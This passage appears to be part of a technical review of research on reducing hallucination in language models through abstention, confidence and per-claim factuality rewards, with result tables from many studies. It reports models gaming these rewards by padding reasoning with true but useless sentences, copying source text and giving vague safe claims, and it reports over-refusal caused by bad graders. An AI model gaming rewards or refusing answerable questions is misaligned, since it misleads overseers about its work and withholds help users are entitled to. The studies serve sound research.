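A more common approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is false. If a probe succeeds, the activity contains some information related to the error, but the model may not use that information when it answers. Similarly, the assistant in *Machine Bullshit* could still identify the facts in a multiple-choice question after it had stopped reporting them to shoppers.

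*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) compared several detectors on Llama models. Simple linear probes, which add up weighted activity values, often matched or beat more complex methods, and no method was best everywhere. But detectors trained on one set of questions failed to generalise even to similar sets. A probe that had learned to detect the model's uncertainty should generalise better, so these probes may instead have learned features of a particular dataset, such as which topics tend to produce errors.

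Even a successful probe may add little to the information available from a model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first built a strong detector from output information, then added hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended answers and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

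The internal activity contained only a little extra information. This weakens the hope of finding truths there that the model doesn't express, but it doesn't show that models lack relevant knowledge. If a model's doubt already shows in its output, for instance as a low probability for the words it chose, hidden states would add little even if they represented that doubt clearly.

How a study defines hallucination can also settle part of the question in advance. *D-Score* (2026) looks for hallucination in the path a model's hidden states take during a single pass over a text, without training a separate classifier. It defines "model-internal hallucination" as an unsupported claim to which the model assigns low belief. This definition includes cases like the brownie links but excludes any falsehood the model represents as true. If R1's internal activity represented the invented dissertation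 title as true, a detector of low belief should not flag it.

Yao and colleagues reported the most direct evidence on reasoning training, a loss of internal information about uncertainty, but the apparent copying error in their figures makes it hard to rely on. A better test would compare copies of one model saved before and after reinforcement learning, using the same questions and checking that the probe works on each copy. If signs of doubt stayed equally clear while abstentions fell, training would have taught the model to answer despite them. If the signs faded, training would have damaged the model's ability to tell what it knows, leaving it less information to draw on when rewarded for admitting doubt.

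## Trials of rewards for admitting uncertainty

Suppose a model answers one question eight times during GRPO training and gives one right answer, six wrong answers and one "I don't know". The table shows how strongly GRPO raises or lowers the probability of each reply, first with an answer-match reward and then with one that also subtracts a point for a wrong answer.

| Reply | Answer-match reward | Push | Reward with a penalty | Push |
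|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (one reply) | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +2.33 |
| Wrong (six replies) | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.54 |
| "I don't know" (one reply) | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.90 |

The answer-match reward discourages the abstention and each wrong answer equally. With the penalty, training makes the abstention more likely and the wrong answers less likely. Training reinforces the right answer most in both cases, so a model that can find the answer should still learn to give it.

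With the penalty, training encourages abstention only when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1. If four replies are right, three are wrong and one is an abstention, the average reward is above zero and the abstention gets −0.13. If seven are wrong and one is an abstention, the abstention gets +2.65, whereas the answer-match reward gives all eight replies the same score and the model learns nothing. This works only if at least one reply in the group is "I don't know".

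### The same training with two rewards

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried both rewards on copies of the same models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions for models that can consult retrieved documents. A language model judged the answers. Their answer-match reward gave −1 instead of 0 to every response except a right answer, but this change makes no difference after GRPO's scaling. The table shows the share of all questions that each model got right and wrong, averaged over CRAG and three other factual tests.

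| Model | Before training | Answer-match reward | Reward with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1% right, 53.1% wrong | 36.7% right, 63.3% wrong | 31.0% right, 20.5% wrong |
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7% right, 61.4% wrong | 28.6% right, 70.6% wrong | 18.6% right, 12.9% wrong |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7% right, 54.1% wrong | 52.2% right, 47.7% wrong | 44.4% right, 18.8% wrong |
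| Qwen, with documents | 38.6% right, 46.5% wrong | 47.9% right, 50.1% wrong | 37.6% right, 14.6% wrong |

This study comes closer than most work to the experiment that Yu and colleagues called for, because it changes the reward while keeping the starting model and data the same. It tests both the remedy and the suspected cause, the answer-match reward. When the models had to answer from memory, that reward raised wrong answers by 9 to 10 points and almost eliminated abstention. When they had documents to consult, it lowered Llama's errors by 6 points and raised Qwen's by 4. Answer-match rewards seem to encourage models to make up answers most when they have no way of finding the right one.

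Compared with the answer-match reward, the penalty reduced wrong answers by 29 to 58 per hundred questions and right answers by 6 to 10. The models still answered too often on MuSiQue, a test whose questions require several linked facts. Both models gave more wrong answers than right ones there, with or without documents, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

In a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while right answers stayed at about 51%. GPT-5 got 28.3% wrong on the same tests, but it also got 65% right.

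The caution carried over to mathematics. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its accuracy rose slightly. For comparison, Wei and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a copy of the model to reply "I don't know" to the training questions that the original had failed in all of 256 attempts. That copy refused 91% of the GSM8K problems and got 2% right. One likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the phrase, while reinforcement learning compares the phrase with the model's own attempts at the same question.

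### How much should an abstention earn?

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns r, answering pays when its chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with three values of r and tested it on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
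| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising r from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 per hundred questions and right answers by about one. Raising it further to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 and right answers by another 6.1. If nothing else changed, 63% of the answers withheld in that second step were right. In theory, those answers should have had a 50–75% chance of being right, so the reward controlled this model's caution roughly as predicted.

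In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that the same reward can make one model stop answering and another only answer less often. They trained IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen: right, wrong, abstained |
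|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

With r at −0.5, abstaining earns no more than a random pick among the four options, and neither model ever abstained. At the highest r, the models probably behaved differently because their accuracy differed. Before training and without the fifth option, Granite answered 47% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones does best by always abstaining once the threshold is above its average accuracy. Granite's accuracy was below the 65% threshold and it stopped answering, while Qwen's was just above it and it continued.

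However, training Qwen with r = 0.3 reduced both its wrong and its right answers by 17 per hundred questions. The untrained model it was compared with could also choose "I don't know". The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

With reinforcement learning alone, Granite never learned to abstain on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, it answered "I don't know" on 0.03% of them, even though the prompt allowed it, so only about one in 400 groups of eight replies would contain an abstention for GRPO to reinforce. In another run, Jha and colleagues fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning, on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. The version without fine-tuning got 66% right and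 34% wrong. Fine-tuning therefore avoided eight wrong answers per 100 problems but lost 31 right ones, which few users would accept.

A bad grader can also cause over-refusal. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a simple rule-based check, Llama abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. The rules probably rejected many right answers because of their wording. If so, most attempts lost a point, and the model learned to abstain instead.

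### Abstaining only when every attempt fails

In mathematics, a wrong answer is often a slip that another attempt would avoid, so a model that abstains may know enough to answer correctly. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, therefore sampled 16 replies to each question and made the reward for abstaining depend on all of them. An abstention lost a point if any reply was right and earned a point if none was. The reward also covered correct answers, format, and a short "reflection" in which the model judged its draft before giving a final answer.

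The models were trained on GSM8K and tested on it and three other benchmarks. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B trained with this abstention reward to a version trained with the reflection but without the reward. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and the share of questions answered.

| Test | Right, without → with abstention reward | Wrong, without → with abstention reward |
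|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.2% → 85.0% | 14.8% → 8.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 51.2% → 50.9% | 48.8% → 32.6% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no general knowledge) | 70.3% → 69.2% | 29.7% → 21.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 82.1% → 80.9% | 17.9% → 12.6% |

The loss of right answers is very small. Llama-3.1-8B showed much the same pattern, except in science, where it lost about as many right answers as wrong ones. These figures are a better guide than the paper's headline result, a 58–72% fall in its "hallucination proxy", which measures how often the model endorsed a wrong draft, not how often its final answer was wrong.

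The method suits mathematics better than factual questions. In the opening example, the single right answer would make REIN penalise the abstention, even though six replies were wrong. One correct answer to a hard calculation suggests that the model can solve it, but one correct year for an obscure doctorate may be luck. On yes-or-no questions, 16 random guesses almost always include a right one. Huang and colleagues trained only on GSM8K, where lucky guesses are rare, so their results don't show how well the method would work with training on factual questions.

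The group also shows what the model can currently do. Wei and colleagues tried rewarding abstention on questions the model had failed before training began, but this worked no better than the plain penalty. They suggest that the list of failed questions went out of date as the model learned.

### Questions with no answer

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) includes questions that no one can answer. One gives a condition that determines x and asks for x² + y without defining y. The reward for saying "I don't know" to such a question is 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies what is missing. On a question that has an answer, the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for "I don't know."

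On answerable questions, guessing always scores higher than abstaining, even if the model has no idea what the answer is. This reward teaches a model to notice faulty questions, which is different from admitting ignorance. It might help with the *AbstentionBench* question that omits the dog's weight, but probably not with the question about Kalai's dissertation.

Liang, Zhai and Kang fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on examples and then applied GRPO, using a mix with about 30% unanswerable questions. They also trained a version without those questions.

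| | Before training | Trained without unanswerable questions | Abstain-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right | 48.8% | 67.5% | 57.2% |
| Answerable questions: "I don't know" | 18.8% | 0.5% | 20.4% |
| Unanswerable questions: "I don't know" | 9.4% | 4.4% | 68.1% |
| Unanswerable questions: missing information identified | 0.6% | 3.1% | 55.1% |

Training preserved performance on answerable questions relative to the starting model, as the paper concludes, but the middle column shows that Abstain-R1 is 10 points less accurate than the same model could have been. It also refuses a fifth of the questions that it should answer. Without the penalty for needless refusals, it refused 36% of them.

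Part of the gain on unanswerable questions may come from the model learning that it is allowed to abstain and what format to use. Adding five worked examples to the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the untrained model's refusals from 9.4% to 59.2%.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models often identify the missing information early and then keep reasoning. They needed at most about a quarter of the chain of thought to identify it. The paper's reward starts at 0.5, adds 0.5 for a right answer or a justified abstention, and subtracts half the share of the chain that comes after the first sentence that identifies missing information. If that is the tenth of 40 sentences, a justified abstention earns 0.625. Stopping after 12 sentences would raise the reward to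 about 0.92.

One trial involved training four reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 points according to the results section (the abstract gives 14.7%), while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. Chains of thought became 44% shorter. A plain penalty on length reduced accuracy by 9 points, so it matters which part of the reasoning the reward discourages.

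The shorter reasoning isn't the only reason the models abstained better. Models trained on the same questions with no reward for brevity also abstained more, and they lost only 2 points of accuracy. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and training rewarded every version for recognising them.

### Keeping the answer and stating the confidence

A confidence reward lets the model answer every question but penalizes it for misjudging how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues used a reward that gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the model's stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which normally require facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the facts it needed.

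Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, taken across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Answer-match reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
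| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The answer-match reward made calibration worse on subjects outside the training data, and the confidence reward roughly halved the calibration error there without reducing accuracy. But an error of 21 points is still large. A model with that error might assign 70% confidence to answers that are right about half the time.

A low calibration error doesn't show that a model can pick out its false answers, either. A model that was right on 62% of questions and stated 62% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. AUROC, the measure used earlier for error detectors, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, it was 0.50 after answer-match training, which is no better than chance, and 0.69 after training with the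 confidence reward. The stated confidence is therefore informative after the second kind of training, but a randomly chosen wrong answer still gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one about three times in ten.

Calibrated confidence can also come from a separate model. Damani and colleagues left the answer-match model unchanged and trained a second model of the same size to predict whether its answers were right. The predictions had a calibration error of 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 on the other tests. This is nearly as good as changing the reward, but it requires running two models.

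The model trained with the confidence reward also used more tokens, 249 per HotpotQA question against 92 for the answer-match version, because it analysed its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Skipping the analysis cut this to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error to 9 points. In a separate trial on mathematics, a short fine-tuning stage before the reinforcement learning gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 47.8% before training to 43.8%.

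*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score, which on its own can reward a model for deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. The method prevents this by treating the answer as fixed. The model first answers a TriviaQA question, then gives its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and training rewards only that number. The model can't improve its score by changing the answer, but it doesn't learn to answer better either. Each run took seven days on one graphics processor.

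Trials of these rewards report substantially better calibration, including on tests outside the training data. Before training, Llama-3-8B had a calibration error of 35 points on TriviaQA. The two corrected forms of RLHF from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* had similar errors on this test, of 33 and 36 points. Asking the original model the same question several times and using the agreement among its answers as its confidence reduced the error to 11 points, so some of the improvement is possible without these rewards if the model generates several answers to each question.

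Models trained with either confidence reward still give false answers. Damani and colleagues' model got 38% of the HotpotQA questions wrong. Users would also lose the benefit of the training if a product hid the model's stated confidence.

### The price of an avoided error

A model that abstained at random would withhold equal shares of its right and wrong answers. Comparing the actual shares with that baseline shows how well a model chose what to withhold. The last column assumes that training changed only which answers the model withheld.

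| Trial | Compared with | Wrong answers avoided per 100 questions | Right answers lost | Right answers lost if abstaining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama without documents | Answer-match reward | 42.8 | 5.7 | 17.8 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen on MATH | Same training, no abstention reward | 16.2 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| Liang, Zhai and Kang, answerable questions only | Same training, no unanswerable questions | 9.6 | 10.3 | 13.5 |
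| Jha and colleagues, Qwen with r = 0.3 | Untrained model, allowed to abstain | 17.0 | 17.4 | 24.3 |

All four models did better than chance, so each had some information about which of its answers were bad. Abstain-R1 was the least selective on answerable questions, which makes sense because its reward never trained it to recognise which of those it would get wrong. Huang and colleagues' model was the most selective, perhaps because a model can check its working in mathematics but can't check a remembered date that way.

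The largest of these trials used a model with 70 billion parameters, and most used models with 2 to 8 billion. They show that changing the reward can greatly reduce guessing in models of these sizes. They don't show how much guessing would remain in a leading model that already abstains on some of the questions it can't answer.

### Tests that state the penalty

If developers choose models by accuracy, a model trained to abstain can lose to one that guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes "open-rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule in the question. The version used in the paper gives partial credit for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. Giving 75% credit for abstaining creates the same incentives as an error penalty of 3 points when a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0.

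The test of this idea used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model wrote two independent answers to each question, then judged whether they agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The table shows scores per hundred questions without and with this check. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
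|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy (first column) for all four models, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. Yet the first two columns imply that it removed 10 to 32 wrong answers per hundred questions and only 3 to 13 right ones. That is a good trade-off for a method that needs no training, although it requires two answers and a judgement for every question.

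Once the rule was stated, the check raised every score, including those with penalties of 3 and 9. But the second column shows that when errors were penalised, the check helped even if the models didn't know about the penalty. The extra benefit of stating the rule appears when errors carry no penalty, and in that case Kalai and colleagues changed the check. Because abstaining would earn nothing, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in the third column show that a second attempt helps accuracy, but an accuracy test still gives no credit for abstaining.

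A comparison of two smaller models is stronger evidence for stating the scoring rule. On ordinary SimpleQA questions, o4-mini was again more accurate, with 20.6% right against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini, though it also gave many more wrong answers. When the prompt said that only right answers earned credit and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate on the ordinary questions because it guessed less, rather than because it knew less. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy also rose 9 points when it was told to guess.

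Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough when penalties were high. In all but one case, they abstained more as the threshold rose. But without the check, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

### Would the caution carry over to real use?

People who ask a chatbot for a date or a dissertation title rarely say how sure it should be. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule have the advantage of matching this. They point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and a good assistant should infer the difference from the question. An open-rubric test doesn't measure that ability, because it tells the model the stakes. A test could instead leave the rule unstated and set a different penalty for each question, though people would have to agree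 on how much harm each mistake does.

Hedged answers are hard to grade in both training and testing. A reply such as "probably 1998, though I'm not sure" doesn't fit the three grades of right, wrong and abstained, and Kalai and colleagues call for tests that can handle such replies. A grader that marks this reply wrong punishes honesty. A lenient grader that gives credit when 1998 is right and counts the reply as an abstention when it is wrong lets the model add "I'm not sure" to every guess and never lose a point. Most of the training trials avoid the problem by accepting only a fixed phrase or a short list of phrases as an abstention. That makes the reward easy to compute, but it doesn't teach a model to express partial doubt.

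A model might also learn to respond to the wording of a test without becoming more careful elsewhere. Jha and colleagues' prompts told the model to answer only if certain. Tsvilodub and colleagues used one prompt throughout, which warned that information might be missing, so their models could have learned to look for gaps only when warned. Huang and colleagues guarded against this by mentioning "I don't know" as an option in the first phase of training and removing the hint in the second. For open-rubric tests, rewording the rule or describing the stakes in everyday language would show whether a model responds to the rule's meaning or only to its wording. Asking the same questions without the rule would show how the model answers a user who just wants to know the title of a dissertation.

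## Trials of rewards that check each claim

Rewards for abstaining or stating confidence apply to a single final answer, but longer text can make many claims. A biography of Adam Kalai, for example, might name two universities, a dissertation and a dozen papers, and a model could invent any of them. To reward accuracy in such text, researchers check each claim.

### From an answer to a score

The procedure usually has four steps. A language model splits the answer into short claims that can each be true or false. A program searches Wikipedia or the web for passages about each claim. A second model, the grader, reads the passages and marks the claim as supported or unsupported. A formula then turns the marks into a reward. The simplest is precision, the share of claims marked as supported. For example, a sentence describing Yo-Yo Ma as a flutist born in Paris in 1955 makes three claims. Ma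 is a cellist, so a good grader marks only the other two claims as supported, and the precision is 67%.

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used this procedure before reasoning models existed. They had a model write ten biographies of each of 296 people, scored them against Wikipedia, and marked the higher-scoring biography in each pair as preferred. They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely without a separate reward model. In tests on 59 other people, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model made 17.1 supported and 2.0 unsupported claims per biography, compared with 12.2 and 5.2 after ordinary fine-tuning alone.

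People also checked some of the answers from a Llama 1 version. For biographies, accuracy rose by about 26 points according to both the people and the grader. For medical answers, it rose by 27 points according to the grader but only 18 according to the people, so part of the 27-point gain may reflect how the grader scores rather than better answers.

### Three safe claims against ten

Rewarding precision favours answers that make few claims. Suppose a short biography makes three safe claims, all supported, and a long one makes ten, eight of them supported. The short one has a precision of 100% and the long one 80%, so training reinforces the short one, although the long one contains five more supported claims.

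Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward for reasoning models that also counts detail and relevance:

F / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × B

F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Without the relevance term, the two biographies score as follows:

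| | Short: 3 of 3 supported | Long: 8 of 10 supported |
|---|---|---|
| Plain precision | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| F / (T + 1) | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| With detail, λ = 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| With detail, λ = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The long biography scores higher once λ is above about 0.03. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the scores of short answers more than those of long ones, which by itself nearly eliminates the short biography's lead.

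Chen and colleagues worked on long answers because R1 had done worse than DeepSeek-V3 on them. On six tests of long factual answers, graders found support for 55% of V3's claims but only 45% of R1's, although Yao and colleagues had found R1 more accurate than V3 on short questions. Chen's team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, starting with supervised fine-tuning on the most precise of ten sampled answers. This stage alone cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer, which is consistent with the arithmetic for plain precision. They then applied GRPO with several versions of the reward. The last column shows how GPT-4o judged each answer against the original model's.

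| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

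Rewarding precision didn't shorten the answers in this experiment, perhaps because of the 1 in the denominator. But it did make them less useful, and the version with the highest precision got the lowest rating from GPT-4o. In an early run, for example, the model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

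Chen and colleagues chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance, but not for detail, as their main model. Its hallucination rate fell from 55% to 32% of all claims, but it still made about eleven unsupported claims per answer.

### Vague, irrelevant and copied claims

The immigration lawyer's biography scored well because the checker counts every supported claim equally, however little it tells the reader. "Kalai has published on machine learning" counts as one supported claim, and so does the exact title of Kalai's dissertation. A model that is confident in the general statement but not in the title gets a higher reward for giving only the general statement. Adding a reward term for detail doesn't remove this incentive, because several vague claims still score higher than one specific claim.

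The relevance term can be too weak to offset the gain from adding irrelevant claims. Suppose the model adds ten true but irrelevant claims to the long biography. The first term of the reward rises from 8/11 to 18/21, a gain of 0.13, but irrelevance can lower the reward by at most 0.1, the weight Chen and colleagues used. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which reran several of these methods, found the same weakness in practice. With each method, about two fifths of the long answers contained supported claims that didn't address the prompt, and Chen and colleagues' reward rose with the number of such claims.

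A stricter reward gives credit only if every claim is supported. Wang, Yang and colleagues at Peking University and the company Xiaomi tested one in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An answer earned 1 point if all its claims were supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for containing little information and up to 0.2 for faulty formatting. A well-formatted answer with three supported but uninformative claims would therefore earn 0.8, while one with eight supported claims out of ten would earn nothing. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, calculated from the published precision and number of claims.

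| Test | Supported claims per answer, before → after | Unsupported claims per answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact (well-documented topics) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Questions about a supplied document | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

The reward worked very well on biographies, where most of the original model's claims had been wrong. The trained model made far fewer unsupported claims and slightly more supported ones, even though it refused about 30% of the requests. On LongFact, it made two fewer unsupported claims but also six fewer supported ones, which many readers would consider a poor trade.

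Wang and colleagues looked for a better balance between accuracy and detail. When they rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's answer, answers grew longer but were the least accurate of the versions compared on all three tests. When they rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original's, the number of claims hardly changed. They suspect that the judge kept choosing the short, accurate answers because the long originals contained so many errors.

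*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty, ε, for every claim. A supported claim scores 1 − ε and an unsupported one scores −ε, so a claim with probability p of being supported scores p − ε on average. The best policy is to make every claim whose probability is above ε and omit the rest, which applies the threshold rule for abstention to each claim separately. The short biography would score 3 − 3ε and the long one 8 − 10ε, so the long one scores higher if ε is below about 0.71. This makes the trade-off between detail and accuracy explicit, though a vague claim still scores as much as a specific one. The method also gives −1 to any answer that fails a minimum standard of relevance.

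A checklist can address vagueness more directly. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) adds a list of what a full answer to each question should contain, so a biography could lose credit for leaving out the dissertation. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also prepares a list of facts before training, and adds a score from a preference model to keep the answers readable. That score is an approval reward and has the same weaknesses as others of its kind. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, finds that simply subtracting a penalty for hallucination encourages reward hacking in long answers. Its reward groups claims that repeat one another, weights them by importance, and adjusts the penalty based on how well the answer does its medical task.

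A model that receives the source documents can score well more easily by copying sentences from them, since a copied sentence is almost certain to be supported by its source. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models trained on rewards that check each claim learn to copy, and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere. Copying reduces unsupported claims, but a user who asks a question about five documents probably wants more than extracts from them.

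### Grading the reasoning

Graders can also check the chain of thought, which might keep training from reinforcing false steps that happen to lead to a right answer. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) splits the reasoning into facts and checks them against Wikipedia. A right answer earns 2 points. A wrong answer earns −1, plus one fifteenth of a point for each supported fact in the reasoning, up to 15 facts. The correct format earns separate points.

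The facts in the reasoning affect this reward only when the answer is wrong, so a lucky answer reached through false steps still gets full credit. When the answer is wrong, the model can raise its reward by adding true statements to its reasoning. Adding false ones doesn't lower the reward, because the formula counts supported facts without subtracting unsupported ones.

The gains were small. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a distilled 7-billion-parameter version of R1 on reasoning examples, then compared reinforcement learning with and without the reward for facts. The reward raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 4.0% to 4.6% of the questions the model attempted, and raised scores on two other hallucination tests by less than half a point. Without the fine-tuning, adding the reward coincided with a fall from six right answers to two on a 30-question mathematics competition. When *Do Factuality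 Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* applied the method to free-form prompts, the fact check gave no useful signal because it looked up Wikipedia pages by title and the prompts had no titles.

Li and Ng, whose tests had found more hallucination in reasoning models, designed a method that can punish a false step inside a successful answer. Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO) gives each sentence of reasoning a mark of 1 if the supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if the evidence doesn't settle it. The average mark is added to the reward for the final answer. FSPO then adjusts GRPO's push on each token, according to the sentence that contains it:

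| Sentence in the reasoning | In an answer that GRPO would reinforce | In an answer that GRPO would discourage |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Reinforce | Reinforce |
| Not settled by the evidence | Reinforce | Discourage |
| Contradicted | Discourage | Discourage |

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems, using only the ordinary reward for the mathematics. The model's truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its accuracy on HaluEval rose from 48% to 83%. Some of this improvement may come from reinforcement learning in general. But FSPO also did better than plain GRPO on HaluEval and on a mathematics test when both used the same training data, which is better evidence that the sentence marks help.

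Nie and colleagues tested FSPO and their own method, FaithRL, on smaller models that answer questions about a supplied text. When the final answer is right, FaithRL gives 1 to each supported sentence of the reasoning and −1 to each unsupported one. When the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. FaithRL also cuts the reasoning just before an unsupported sentence and has the model continue again from there, so that training can compare the two continuations. The table shows the share of final answers that were faithful to the text, averaged over five tests.

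| Model | Before training | GRPO | FSPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 69.5% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 90.2% | 91.5% |

FSPO hardly changed the two Qwen3 models, although it avoided the damage that GRPO did to the larger one. Nie and colleagues had an interest in showing that their method was better. Faithfulness to a text also differs from truthfulness, which Li and Ng mainly measured. FaithRL did best on all three models, but its advantage may not come mainly from marking sentences. Without the repeated continuations, the distilled model's figure was 67.2%, only a point higher than before training.

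FaithRL did improve the reasoning itself. In the distilled model's correct answers to questions about news articles, the share of unfaithful sentences in the reasoning fell from 21% to 8%. Such sentences can matter even when the answer is right. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on these sentences and kept the hardest of five versions. The model without FaithRL training gave unfaithful answers to these questions 59% of the time.

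Models can also exploit rewards given for each sentence. Nie and colleagues found that the model wrote true sentences that added nothing to the argument, because each one received a point. They therefore penalised sentences that closely repeated earlier ones. This reduces the reward for padding, but a true sentence that is new but irrelevant could still receive full marks.

A chain of thought contains guesses that the model later rejects, and a grader may mistake them for claims. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why checking the whole chain lowered accuracy on LongFact, though it helped on questions about supplied documents. They settled on having the model write a short summary of its reasoning for the grader to check.

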